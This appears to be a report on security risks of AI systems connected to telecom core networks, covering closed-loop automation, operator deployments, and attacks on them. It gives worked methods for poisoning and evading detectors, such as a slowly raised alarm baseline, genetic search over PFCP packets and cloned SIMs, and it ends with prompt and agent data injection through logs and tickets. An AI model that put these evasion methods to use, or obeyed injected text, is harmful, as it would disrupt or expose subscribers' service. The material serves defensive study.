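# Security risks of AI systems with direct access to telecommunications core networks

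## The core network and the AI systems connected to it

The core network is the central part of a telecommunications operator's network, which authenticates customers, sets up their connections and carries traffic between the access networks (radio masts and fixed lines) and external networks. Operators have long automated some of its maintenance with fixed rules, such as restarting a component when a particular alarm appears. Over the past decade they have added machine learning, at first to forecast load and detect faults and later to choose adjustments. Since 2025 some have also run AI agents in live networks. These agents use a language model to plan several steps and use tools, such as database queries or configuration commands.

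How much damage a faulty or manipulated AI system can do depends largely on what it can reach. An error in a traffic forecast does little harm if only a planning engineer sees the forecast, but if the forecast feeds software that reroutes traffic, the error changes the network before anyone has looked at it. The parts of a core network differ a good deal in this respect, which is easiest to see by following one phone as it goes online.

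### From switching on to reaching the internet

A 5G core consists of network functions, which are software components that each do one job, such as managing sessions or storing subscriber records. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, defines these functions and the interfaces between them. The functions exchange requests much as web services do, and *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) describes those interfaces as a natural place to connect AI agents. Some functions belong to the control plane, which determines how the network sets up and routes connections, and others to the user plane, which carries customers' traffic.

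When someone switches on a phone, the core network first authenticates it. A nearby base station forwards the phone's registration request to the Access and Mobility Management Function (AMF), which handles registration and tracks the phone's approximate location. The request contains the subscriber's permanent identifier in encrypted form. The AMF passes the identifier to the Authentication Server Function, which queries Unified Data Management (UDM), the function that manages subscriber records. UDM decrypts the identifier, retrieves the secret key that the operator shares with the SIM card, and uses it to prepare a random challenge and the correct response. The SIM card computes its response from its own copy of the key, and if the two responses match, the core accepts the phone. The phone also checks a value that only a holder of the key can produce, so a stranger's base station cannot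 simply pose as the operator.

Subscriber records usually sit in a separate database, the Unified Data Repository. They identify the customer and list the services included in the subscription. The Unified Data Management function (UDM) also registers which Access and Mobility Management Function (AMF) currently serves each phone. Anyone who can query these records freely can learn roughly where a customer is, and anyone who can alter them can lock the customer out of the network.

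The phone now has a registration but no data connection. It requests one (3GPP's term is a PDU session), and the AMF passes the request to a Session Management Function (SMF). The SMF reads the subscription data, fetches the rules on service quality and charging from the Policy Control Function, and assigns the phone an internet address. It then chooses a gateway, the User Plane Function (UPF), to carry all of the session's packets. The choice depends on location, the service requested and the load on each gateway. The SMF uses a dedicated control interface, N4, to instruct the UPF on which packets belong to the session and where to forward them. It can later use the same interface to change or end the session.

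Beyond the gateway, packets follow ordinary internet routing. Routers in the operator's transport network forward them to its border with other networks. The operator's routers there use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), through which networks announce which internet addresses they can reach. BGP also guides replies, because other networks send traffic for the phone's address towards whichever network has announced a route to it. A session therefore depends on both the SMF's choice of gateway and the routers' choice of path, and anyone who alters either one changes where the customer's packets go.

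Two other systems are not part of this sequence but connect to most of the functions involved. One is lawful interception, which operators use to give authorities the communications they are legally entitled to receive. Under 3GPP's design, an administration function sends the target's identity to interception points in functions such as the AMF, SMF and UPF. The control-plane points record registrations and sessions, the UPF copies the packets, and a delivery system passes both to the authority. Operators keep this system separate from everyday operations, and most of their engineers have no legitimate reason to know whom it targets.

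An AI system can also connect to the operations support system (OSS), the software with which an operator monitors, configures and repairs its network. The OSS collects telemetry (the logs, measurements, traces and alarms that the network produces) and sends configuration changes to the equipment, but it takes no part in individual sessions. It is both the most convenient connection for an AI system and the riskiest, because an account with broad OSS rights can reach far more of the network than any single network function can.

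### Kinds of system, levels of access

Operators connect three kinds of AI system to the core network. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the NGMN Alliance, an association led by mobile operators, also distinguishes between them. A predictive model uses telemetry to estimate, for example, that a gateway will run out of capacity at eight in the evening or that a phone is behaving oddly. A closed-loop optimiser measures the network, selects a change, applies it and measures again without waiting for a person, but always within one narrow task and a fixed set of permitted adjustments. An AI agent works on looser goals. An operator can give it a complaint in plain language, and the agent works out for itself which data to fetch and which tools to use.

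An AI system can have read, propose or execute access to the core network. With read access it can see data. With propose access it can draft a change, which a person or another system must approve. With execute access it can apply the change itself. Any kind of system can have any of these levels, so an operator can limit a very capable agent to reading data, while a modest statistical model may be part of a control loop that disconnects subscribers.

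### A prediction that ends a session

The standard 5G component for predictive models is the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), a part of the core that collects network data and supplies predictions to other functions. *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (Romero and Suyama, 2025) counts one use for it in 3GPP's Release 15, 10 in Release 16, and 23 in Release 19. The first was reporting the load on a network slice (a virtual network reserved for one type of service). The list now includes the movements of individual phones, their communication patterns, congestion, and abnormal behaviour. Release 17 also split NWDAF into one part that trains models and another that runs them, so a model may be trained in one place and used in another.

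Other functions subscribe to these analytics and may act on them. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (Shafiei Ardestani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete loop built on open-source 5G software, with simulated phones and a simulated base station. Of the six earlier projects it compares, only one had closed the loop.

In their loop, the UPF counts the packets in every flow it handles and periodically reports the counts to NWDAF, identifying each flow by its source and destination addresses and ports. NWDAF stores the reports and uses them to build a graph whose points are internet addresses and whose connecting lines are weighted by the number of packets sent. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies a phone's behavior as botnet-like or not based on the phone's position in this graph. If the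 result is botnet-like, NWDAF notifies the SMF, which orders the UPF over N4 to release the phone's session. In its specification, 3GPP suggests this response to a suspected attack and adds that the SMF may refuse the phone new sessions for a set period.

In the test, a simulated phone scanned 20 servers for open web proxies, as a bot might. The researchers set the UPF to report every one, three or five seconds and repeated each setting 20 times. The loop detected the phone and cut it off in all three settings, and it did so faster when the interval was shorter. Most of the delay came from waiting until NWDAF had enough traffic to recognise the pattern. A longer wait can make detection more accurate, but it also gives an attacker more time.

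The evaluation measured speed and computing load but not how often the model disconnects an uninfected phone, which matters most to customers. The training data also differed from traffic on a working network. The botnet traffic came from an older public dataset, and the harmless traffic came from scripts that the researchers ran on their own simulated phones. The prototype shows that standard components can support such a loop, but not whether an operator should trust one with real subscribers.

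NWDAF has only read access in this loop, since it cannot act on a session. The SMF has always had execute access, because ending sessions is one of its functions. Once the SMF acts on every notification automatically, a false prediction ends a session just as a false command would. The loop as a whole therefore has execute access, and an attacker would target it. An auditor who checked only NWDAF's permissions would miss this and record a harmless read-only system.

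### An optimiser that moves traffic

The second loop concerns the transport network, whose routers connect base stations, gateways and the network border. Many operators now use a central routing controller to calculate paths instead of leaving this to each router. The controller holds a map of the whole network and writes the forwarding instructions into the routers. Ameur and colleagues give ONOS, OpenDaylight and TeraFlowSDN as examples. All three have interfaces that let other software, including AI agents, request particular routes or trigger a reconfiguration when a model predicts a shift in traffic.

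Suppose two routes lead from a gateway site to the border, each with a capacity of 100 gigabits per second. One carries 70 and the other 20. The optimiser reads the traffic counters and forecasts that the first route will reach 95 within 15 minutes. A common goal is to minimise the highest ratio of traffic to capacity on any link. Moving 35 gigabits per second to the second route would leave the two at 60% and 55% of capacity. The optimiser sends that request to the controller, which reprograms the routers. The optimiser then reads the counters again to check whether the forecast was right and the change worked.

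The optimiser can always read the counters, but its control over the routes depends on how the operator has configured the controller. If the controller holds each request until an engineer confirms it, the optimiser can only propose route changes; if the controller applies requests as they arrive, the optimiser can execute them. The optimiser sends the same message in both cases. The controller can also check that a requested path exists and contains no loop, but it cannot determine from the request alone whether the predicted surge was real.

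Engineers cannot approve each change individually when a control loop acts too quickly. For the radio network, the NGMN Alliance distinguishes slow optimisation from loops that act within ten milliseconds to one second. With these faster loops, people can only decide beforehand what the loop may adjust and by how much, and then watch what it does.

### An agent that repairs a fault

The third loop runs through the OSS. The NGMN Alliance gives the example of a customer who reports a fault. A coordinating agent reads the ticket, interprets the request and assigns the investigation to an agent for the radio network, which may divide the work among subordinate agents. If the radio agent finds a possible cause but has little confidence in it, the coordinating agent calls on a second agent, for the core. The two may name different causes and recommend conflicting repairs, in which case the coordinating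 agent compares their evidence and chooses one.

Up to this point the agents need only read access, but to a lot of data: alarms, logs, past tickets and the map of the network. A repair drafted by an agent is still only a proposal. In NGMN's sketch, an agent carries out the repair on its own if the estimated risk is low, perhaps after a trial on a digital twin (a model of the network), while a person approves or supervises risky repairs. The agents then check that service has returned. If the fault is in broken hardware, an engineer goes to the site to fix it.

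The bot detector and the traffic optimiser take numbers as input. The agent in this loop also takes text from tickets and written repair procedures, and NGMN expects agents to turn such procedures into sequences of commands.

An agent's reach is also harder to establish. NGMN expects agents to use the existing optimisers and controllers as tools, each with a limited and already tested function, rather than replace them. This is sensible, since a proven controller is more predictable than a language model. But an agent with no direct permissions on a router may still move traffic by calling the routing controller, or by assigning the job to another agent that can. To find out what an agent can change, an operator has to trace every tool and subordinate agent it can use, including those it reaches through other agents. NGMN accordingly counts fine-grained permissions and complete audit trails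 among the conditions for using agents at all.

The sketch describes a target rather than current practice. According to NGMN, fault management in core networks in 2026 still generally relies on preset rules. These rules cope poorly with changing conditions, apply only within one part of the network, and leave difficult cases to teams who must coordinate manually.

### TM Forum's autonomy levels

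The industry uses a scale from TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, to compare how far operators have moved from one state to the other.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People run the network; software at most displays its condition |
| 1 | Assisted | Software performs single repetitive tasks that people have scripted |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Software runs closed loops for particular equipment under preset rules; people do most of the analysis and take the decisions |
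| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Software detects changes and adjusts within one part of the network; people take major decisions and handle faults that span several parts |
| 4 | High autonomy | Software predicts, decides and acts across the whole network within policies that people set; people deal with exceptions |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Software runs every service throughout its life, including situations nobody foresaw |

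The scale describes how an operator divides work between people and software. It does not measure security, and an operator's level does not reliably indicate how much access its software has. An operator at level 2 can have a loop with full execute access to one type of equipment, while another may reach level 3 with a person confirming every important step. The move from level 3 to level 4 matters most for security, because people then no longer take part in decisions routinely and are called in only when the software cannot handle a situation.

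According to the NGMN Alliance, most operators in August 2026 were at level 2 or 3 and hoped to reach level 4 over the next few years in selected tasks where the savings are greatest. A survey by IBM, which sells automation software to operators, found a lower level, averaging 1.9 across the parts of the network. In that survey, 6% of operators reported being at level 4 and 22% expected to be there within three years. Operators assess themselves and can be at different levels in different tasks, so the two accounts can reasonably differ. Both put the typical operator below the point at which software acts alone across the network. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) similarly reports that in November operators were deploying agents that analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, but that most still only hoped to have agents carry out actions without a person.

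### What operators actually run

Deutsche Telekom has gone further than most operators and published more about its work. Its RAN Guardian, named for the radio access network (the masts and antennas), went live in Germany in November 2025. The launch announcement, by Geelen, describes several agents working in sequence. One searches public sources, including social media, for upcoming events and estimates how many people will attend. Another checks whether the nearby antennas can handle the crowd, monitors the load during the event and recommends adjustments. A third carries out the adjustments by reallocating capacity or changing configurations, and records the result. These steps match the progression from read to propose to execute almost exactly. The first agent also takes in text written by strangers, although according to the announcement it verifies what it collects.

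*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026) gives figures for RAN Guardian's first months. The system triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets in its first month. During the carnival season it identified about 130 events with over 10,000 expected visitors each and checked the 611 mobile sites that served them. Five of those sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted them. These are the company's own figures, and they cover activity and speed but not wrong or reversed actions. They show that execute access is real but was limited to a handful of radio sites at a time, where a bad setting would have disrupted service at a local event without affecting the rest of the country.

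Deutsche Telekom designed the successor, MINDR (Multi-Agentic Intelligent Network Diagnostics & Remediation), to diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core networks together. Deutsche Telekom (2026) explains in a factsheet that several agents jointly examine each suspected cause to weed out false alarms. By early 2026, the company had finished testing the design and planned the first production releases for later that year. In RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network operations*, Arash Ashouriha, the company's head of technology innovation, called MINDR a first big step towards an autonomous network and expected new capabilities every six to nine months. By October, Tomás (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the operator was extending its agents beyond the radio network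 while keeping human approval for critical changes. The company lets agents make changes themselves when a mistake would stay local, but has them only propose changes when it would spread. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends heavily on who classifies a change as critical and on what information.

Elisa, the Finnish operator, started earlier and with older techniques. According to RCR Wireless News, Elisa's algorithms read the health reports that radio cells send at regular intervals, take a corrective action and then verify that performance has recovered. For some faults, the system can try several remedies in order, from mild to drastic. It is a closed loop with execute access and uses no language model. The Hungarian telecom group 4iG, a customer of Elisa's software arm, says the automated operations centre can handle every alarm in Elisa's own network and has reduced incidents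 by 71%. More recently, Elisa put the reduction at over 80% (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*).

Elisa sells this software to other operators, so it has an interest in reporting good results. Still, there is no reason to doubt that the loop works, and a long record of fewer incidents is a fair argument for automation, because people also make configuration mistakes and are slower to notice them. However, "handling" an alarm can mean repairing a fault, opening a ticket or filtering out a duplicate, and only the repair requires execute access. The actions that RCR Wireless News describes take place at radio cells. TelecomTV's *Elisa and Google Cloud expand collaboration to deliver AI-driven autonomous networks* presents extending agents to the transport network and the core as the two companies' aim for a later project.

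Other announcements concern trials. Telefónica Deutschland has completed a proof of concept with Blue Planet, the software business of the equipment maker Ciena, in which agents designed complex products such as 5G network slices. Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing* places the agents in the operator's service orchestration environment, the part of the OSS that assembles a service from components across the network. This position is powerful because a fault in a slice's design affects every customer on the slice. However, a proof of concept tests whether agents can do the task, and is little evidence of what they may do later in the live network.

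The gap between specification and implementation is even wider for NWDAF. Romero and Suyama note that 3GPP tends to write its specifications about five years before anyone implements them. They examined 23 research projects and found that researchers often chose topics based on the data they could obtain. At the time, none of the most widely used open-source 5G cores had added NWDAF to its official version. Commercial suppliers may be ahead of the open-source projects. Even so, a standard that permits the SMF to disconnect phones based on a model's output is not evidence that many operators have enabled this.

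The working systems with documented execute access act mainly on the radio network, and operators are moving towards the core. Starting with the radio network makes sense for safety, because a radio site serves one neighbourhood while a core function may serve millions of people. It also means that experience from radio sites is a weak guide to how much harm a mistake in the core would do.

### What is at stake

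Lost service is the most visible of the possible harms, because customers and the operator notice it at once. An AI system can end a single phone's session, as in the NWDAF prototype, or disrupt service for many customers. If an agent misconfigures UDM, phones across the country may fail to register even though every mast is working. If it overloads a gateway, all the sessions on that gateway suffer.

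Diverted traffic can go unnoticed for longer because the customer's connection still works. The packets take a path that someone else has chosen, perhaps through equipment where an attacker can record, delay or discard them. Changing the SMF's choice of gateway can divert traffic for selected subscribers, and changing the transport routes can divert it for everyone behind a particular site. Access to the border routers can spread the effect further, since a false BGP announcement also alters the paths that other companies' networks choose.

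An AI system needs only read access to the network to expose communications. The prototype detected bots using UPF reports of which addresses each phone exchanged packets with, and how many packets. Such records are communications metadata, which show who communicated with whom, when, for how long and from where, but not the content. Some AI systems in the network handle content too. Deutsche Telekom's Magenta AI call assistant, which RCR Wireless News describes as built into the network, can answer calls, summarise conversations and translate them as people speak. The lawful interception system holds the most sensitive material. From the list of targets alone, a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group would learn which of its people the authorities are watching.

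## False measurements that mislead prediction and fault detection

A predictive model relies on measurements from other components, so an attacker who falsifies them can cause a wrong forecast even if the model's software is intact and its permissions are correct. Some of these attacks do not require breaking into the core, because ordinary phones generate much of the data.

### How a number reaches a model

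NWDAF collects most of its data by subscribing to particular kinds of events at other network functions, which send reports either at a set interval or whenever the event happens. It stores these reports in a database. Daniel, Alhussein and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled NWDAF*, built an open-source version that subscribes to the AMF and the SMF and receives registrations, session set-ups and handovers (a phone's moves from one base station to another) as they occur. The UPF supplies traffic volumes, and in the bot-detecting loop of Shafiei Ardestani and colleagues the model receives only these counts, not the packets. Software then converts the reports into the model's input variables, or features, such as the number of addresses a phone has contacted.

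Subscribers' devices cannot write to this database, but they cause the events it records. For example, a phone that reconnects every minute produces accurate records of strange behaviour. The bot detector also uses the number of addresses that send packets to a phone, which outsiders can influence if their packets reach the phone. The researchers did not test whether someone could make an uninfected phone look infected in this way.

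Compromised equipment can report false measurements. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious radio cell falsifies its own performance figures so that a model overestimates its service quality and the network steers more phones to it. The attacker must know which steering method the network uses in order to train a substitute model and test false figures on it first. This attack targets the radio network, but a compromised core gateway that reports its own load could mislead a model in the same way.

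A compromised network function is worse, because it can report falsely on every customer it serves. An attacker can also tamper with the model itself. *Hierarchical Network Data Analytics Framework for B5G Network Automation* (2023) proposes a central NWDAF that trains models and sends them to local NWDAFs, and warns that an attacker between them could change a model's parameters in transit. Data suppliers can tamper with a model earlier, by altering its training data. For example, anyone who had altered the bot detector's public training data could have influenced the model before the researchers connected it to a network.

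### Poisoning and evasion

*Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines poisoning as manipulating training data so that a model learns incorrectly, and evasion as manipulating data so that a model misclassifies it or detects nothing. The definitions follow the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

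Let D be the training data and θ(D) the parameters that minimise the model's error on D. A poisoner adds a set of records P, usually limited to some fraction of D, chosen to maximise the error of θ(D ∪ P) on the data that matters to the operator. An evader leaves θ unchanged and alters the model's input instead. Suppose a detector gives each input x a suspicion score s(x) and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold τ. The evader starts with a malicious input x for which s(x) ≥ τ and looks for an altered version x′ with s(x′) < τ. x′ may differ from x only in features the attacker controls, and the attack must still work.

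A poisoner needs a way to insert or alter data that the operator will later train on, and must then wait for the training. An evader needs to influence only the live input, but usually also needs some idea of how the model will react to it. Such knowledge also helps poisoners. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) points out that an attacker who can approximate the model can pick the most influential records to alter.

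The distinction between falsifying live inputs and poisoning training data is less clear when a model keeps learning during operation, because each live reading is also training data. An attacker can then use a false reading both to mislead the model's current output and to corrupt its training.

### Phones that jump across the map

NWDAF's forecasts of subscribers' movements are among the few core analytics that researchers have attacked directly. The network can use these forecasts to reserve capacity at a phone's next location before it arrives. Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks* as the first study of attacks on the models that make these forecasts. The team, from Lund University and Ericsson, could not obtain real movement records for privacy reasons, so it simulated them using the published layout of an Indian operator's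 network.

The simulation covered five days, four for training and one for testing, with 10,000 subscribers in each of three groups. Office workers commuted, taxi drivers travelled to random destinations, and street vendors wandered within a small area. The model predicted which base station a phone would connect to and roughly how long it would stay. Before any attack, it got both right for 75.2% of the office workers' events, 44.8% of the taxi drivers' and 37.6% of the vendors'.

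The assumed attacker owns or hijacks devices and copies the SIM identity of one onto another. In the most effective attack, two devices with the same identity sit near different base stations. They take turns connecting, so the network records one subscriber jumping back and forth even though neither device has to move. Groups of five or ten clones did less damage per device because more of them were idle at any moment. Over ten time steps, ten devices produced 50 records when split into pairs, 20 in groups of five and ten in a single group. Carrying a bundle of phones along a street, which once created a false traffic jam on Google Maps, had little effect. It slightly raised accuracy for the taxi drivers because the bundle's movements were easier to predict than theirs.

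With 100 hostile devices, the model's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 40%, but its accuracy for legitimate subscribers did not noticeably change. The average fell because the hostile devices added many events that the model predicted wrongly. Even if the model got all of these events wrong, they would have to make up about 47% of all events to lower the average that much. In the data that the team used to test its defence, 200 devices attacking in cloned pairs generated 142,560 events, while the 10,000 office workers generated 110,811.

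The damage to real subscribers would come later. An operator that sees accuracy collapse may conclude that people's habits have changed and retrain the model on recent records, including the hostile ones, thereby poisoning its own model. The researchers expect predictions for legitimate subscribers to get worse at that point, but they left the retraining experiment to future work.

As a defence, Al Atiiq and colleagues used K-means, a standard algorithm that groups records around central points, to separate hostile records before retraining. They say this worked because the cloned devices stayed connected for the same length of time at every stop, while real people's stays varied. An attacker could randomise the length of the stays, though longer stays would produce fewer false records. The test data also made the defence easier, because it contained about 700,000 hostile records and 800,000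 legitimate ones, a far more even balance than an operator is likely to face.

Other studies mostly cover systems outside the core. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, attacked models that switch off radio cells to save energy. Several sites trained their own models and shared the parameters, so corruption at one site could spread to the rest. In simulation, two forms of poisoning reduced network performance by 34% and 77%, which is closer to a measure of harm than a fall in average accuracy.

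*Wild Networks* (2022) found some limits on what attackers can do by sending misleading traffic from their own devices without knowing the model. Poisoning the training data affected the wider network only after attackers had altered at least half of their devices' traffic records. Misleading a trained model changed only the predictions for the attackers' own devices. But the network uses those predictions to allocate shared resources, so other customers can still lose capacity.

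### Attack packets that look normal

Operators also use models to detect attacks on the core itself, and here the evidence on evasion is more recent and more direct. *SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, presented in February 2026) tested detectors that monitor PFCP, the protocol the SMF uses to instruct the UPF over the N4 interface. An attacker who can forge PFCP messages can delete customers' sessions or make the UPF drop their packets.

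The researchers used 5G-Attacks, a public dataset with five kinds of PFCP attack. They trained 12 detectors only on normal traffic, using 21,341 packets, so that each learned to flag departures from it. They also built four ensembles, which feed the scores of five detectors into another classifier. The test set contained 4,732 normal packets and 1,085 attack packets.

To evade a detector, the simulated attacker changed only features it could set without breaking the protocol's rules or defeating the attack's purpose. A genetic algorithm generated variants of each packet, kept those with the lowest suspicion scores, recombined them and tried again, up to 100 times. The attacker did not know the detector's internal workings but could see its scores and knew how it turned packets into features. The genetic search often fooled the better detectors, while a single random change almost never did.

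The table shows five of the 16 detectors, with and without robust scaling, a preparation step that reduces the influence of extreme values. The evasion rates are for the more successful of two genetic algorithms.

| Detector | Robust scaling | Attack packets detected before evasion | Normal packets wrongly flagged | Altered attack packets that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histograms (HBOS) | No | 97.7% | Under 1% | 98.4% |
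| Histograms (HBOS) | Yes | 94.6% | 3% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours (kNN) | No | 53.3% | Under 1% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours (kNN) | Yes | 53.3% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Isolation forest | No | 95.8% | 12% | 49.0% |
| Isolation forest | Yes | 96.9% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Principal components (PCA) | No | 78.2% | 31% | 0% |
| Principal components (PCA) | Yes | 78.2% | 31% | 0% |
| Ensemble (HKLIP) | No | 100% | Under 1% | 98.4% |
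| Ensemble (HKLIP) | Yes | 98.8% | Under 1% | 50.0% |

The ensemble's detection rate fell from 100% of attack packets to less than 2% once the attacker adapted. A high score on an ordinary test is therefore poor evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who is trying to evade it.

Scaling repairs the histogram detector less than the detection rate suggests, because floods, which bombard a function with messages, account for 1,026 of the 1,085 attack packets in the test. The scaled detector caught all the floods but none of the other four attacks, including the forged deletions and modifications that do the most precise damage to customers. Four detectors, including PCA, resisted evasion with or without scaling, but they were weak to begin with. Two missed nearly half of the undisguised attack packets, and the other two flagged between 23% and 32% of normal packets, so many false alarms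 that engineers in a busy core would soon ignore them.

Isolation forest with scaling offers the best compromise in these results, but it still raises a false alarm for roughly one normal packet in eight. Manca and colleagues tuned the ensembles on a validation set that, by their own count, contained packets from the same kinds of attack as the test set, so the ensembles' near-perfect starting scores may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

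The experiment also makes evasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers assumed that an attacker can already inject PFCP messages, which normally requires a foothold inside the core, and can see the detector's scores, which an operator can hide. They altered the packets' features but did not rebuild complete traffic and send it to a working gateway, so some of the disguised packets might fail as attacks.

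### Moving the baseline slowly

Many detectors compare traffic with a moving baseline, because a fixed one would sound an alarm every evening when people start streaming. Take a baseline b that the system updates after each reading x:

b(t+1) = 0.9 b(t) + 0.1 x(t)

An alarm sounds when x exceeds the baseline, b, by more than 15. The baseline begins at 100, so a sudden jump in x to 184 would trigger the alarm at once.

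If an attacker keeps traffic exactly 14 above the baseline, the first reading is 114, which raises no alarm, and the new baseline is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 114 = 101.4. The next reading can then be 115.4. The baseline rises by 1.4 at every step, a tenth of the gap, and reaches 170 after 50 steps. Traffic of 184 then passes as normal. With one reading every five minutes, this takes a little over four hours.

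Real traffic fluctuates, so the attacker has to leave a margin. Staying 9 above the baseline instead of 14 would lengthen the climb to 78 steps. The attacker must also use the raised baseline promptly, because it falls back towards 100 once traffic returns to normal and loses about two-thirds of the rise within ten steps.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested a related attack on measurements from Abilene, an American research backbone with 12 sites. Each week the detector learned how traffic on all the links normally rose and fell together, and the following week it flagged readings that did not fit that pattern. Before any tampering, it missed 4% of simulated flooding attacks. The researchers then added meaningless traffic at a single compromised site, so that the detector came to treat large swings along one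 route as normal. Adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks to 24%. When they increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, an attack had a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

Any detector that learns what is normal from recent traffic is vulnerable to some degree to slow drift in false measurements, but how serious this is depends on the limits placed on its learning. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved this for detectors that measure how far a reading lies from a continuously updated centre. An attacker can effectively move an unconstrained centre, but suitable constraints, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, put a strict upper bound on what the attacker can gain. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, also reported that a type of continuously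 trained neural network for industrial control systems was robust to poisoning.

### From a wrong prediction to a failure

If a movement forecast is wrong, the network reserves capacity at a site the phone never visits and none at the site it moves to. The customer may notice a slower connection or a poor handover, and the operator pays for idle equipment. Even across a whole city, these errors rarely cut anyone off.

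A missed fault can do more harm because it has time to grow. If the baseline in the example tracks the load on a gateway that starts to drop packets at 150, the detector will still accept 184 as normal, so engineers will first hear of the problem from customers.

False readings can also trigger an alarm when there is no fault. In the same example, suppose a compromised component reports a load of 60 for ten steps while the true load is 100. The alarm responds only to high readings, so it does not sound while the baseline falls to about 74. When the component resumes accurate reporting, a normal load of 100 is 26 above the baseline and sets off the alarm. This attack requires control over the reports, so a subscriber could not carry it out by sending extra traffic. If the alarm only opens a ticket, an engineer loses time and may replace a working part.

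If the alarm feeds a closed loop, the system may take the healthy gateway out of service. Suppose three gateways each carry 60 units of traffic and can each handle 100. After the false alarm, the remaining two carry 90 each. If the attacker triggers a second false alarm and another gateway is removed, the last one receives 180 units and drops almost half. Every command would be authorised, and the logs would show the automation following its rules.

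### What the defences catch and miss

Authenticating the data is a natural first step. *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (Teppo, 2024), a presentation by a security specialist at the equipment maker Ericsson, puts conventional controls before any specialised protection for models. These controls restrict access to training data and models and verify where both come from. A digital signature would reveal whether someone had altered a report or a model in transit. The attacks in the *SAGE-5GC* test all exploited the lack of authentication on PFCP messages. Authenticating those messages would stop an outsider from forging them, with or without a detection model.

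A signature proves who sent a number but doesn't prove that the number is true. A compromised gateway's false reports carry valid signatures, and so would the AMF's records of the jumping phones. Permissions can also fail. Network functions present tokens that are supposed to limit which services they can use, but *Cross-Service Token* (2025) describes an attack on free5GC, an open-source 5G core, in which a valid token for one service gave access to resources belonging to another.

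Cross-checks between independent sources can catch false measurements even when they come from an authenticated source. Traffic that leaves a gateway should also appear in the counters of the next router, so if the gateway reports 60 and the router reports 100, one of them is wrong. The comparison does not show which one, and it helps only if the attacker controls just one of them. 3GPP's *TR 33.738* (2023) examines the use of NWDAF to detect misbehaving network functions, but NWDAF may get its evidence from the function under suspicion. Cross-checks also miss the slow drift when the attacker sends real traffic, because the gateway, the router and the base station all count the same packets correctly.

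Robust training limits how much any group of records can change the model. One simple method is to give equal weight to each subscriber instead of each event. The 100 cloned devices in the mobility study accounted for nearly half of the events, but they appeared in the network as only 50 subscribers among 10,000. Replacing averages with medians also helps, as long as hostile records remain a minority. Filtering out unusual groups before training helps too, but a filter cannot easily distinguish an attack from a rare event the model should learn. Al Atiiq and colleagues left large crowds out of their simulation, and the crowd at a football final might look at least as unusual as the cloned phones. None of these measures prevents evasion after training. Teppo recommends cleaning training data and monitoring its distribution, but says that the suitability of such methods needs further investigation.

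Fixed physical limits are hard to poison because they are not learned from data. A subscriber cannot cross a state in one minute, so the core can exclude the most extreme jumps from the training data. Attackers could respond by placing the clones near neighbouring base stations. To detect slow drift, the operator can keep an old baseline for comparison, as the detectors in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) do. In the worked example, a detector that still compared readings with 100 would sound an alarm at the second reading, but it would also do so on any busy evening. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* suggests monitoring how fast the baseline moves, freezing it when the movement looks abnormal, and asking an analyst to approve large changes. These measures work less well against an attacker who raises traffic no faster than it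 normally rises at that hour.

A ceiling on the baseline is cruder but more dependable. If the operator sets it at 130, the attacker reaches it after 22 steps, and the highest traffic that can pass without an alarm is 145 instead of 185. That is still 45 above the true level, and whether this margin is safe depends on how much traffic the gateway can carry. The operator will also have to raise the ceiling as customers' traffic grows.

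## Deceptive text in logs and alarms read by AI agents

Attackers can mislead a predictive model with false measurements. An AI agent also reads text, such as log entries, alarm descriptions, tickets and repair procedures, some of which comes from people outside the company. In a prompt injection, an attacker adds text to this material to change what the agent does. The attacker only needs a way to get a few sentences into something the agent will read, which requires no access to the agent's software and often no account on the network.

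### Why a language model mixes data and instructions

A conventional database program can mark a customer's name as data and will then store it as a name, even if it contains a command. A language model may instead follow a command in a log, because the agent's software joins the operator's instructions, the current task and the retrieved logs into one text before each step, and the model generates its next step from the whole text. Training makes the model tend to give the operator's instructions more weight than the logs, but nothing in the software enforces this.

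Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, put this formally. Let I be the instructions, T the data that the agent can trust and U the data that outsiders can influence. In a ticket, T includes the sender's identity, which the ticket system fills in, and U is the description that the customer typed. An attacker adds text A to U. In the familiar kind of attack, the model treats A as an instruction:

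LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

The researchers also describe a newer kind, agent data injection, in which the model mistakes A for trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

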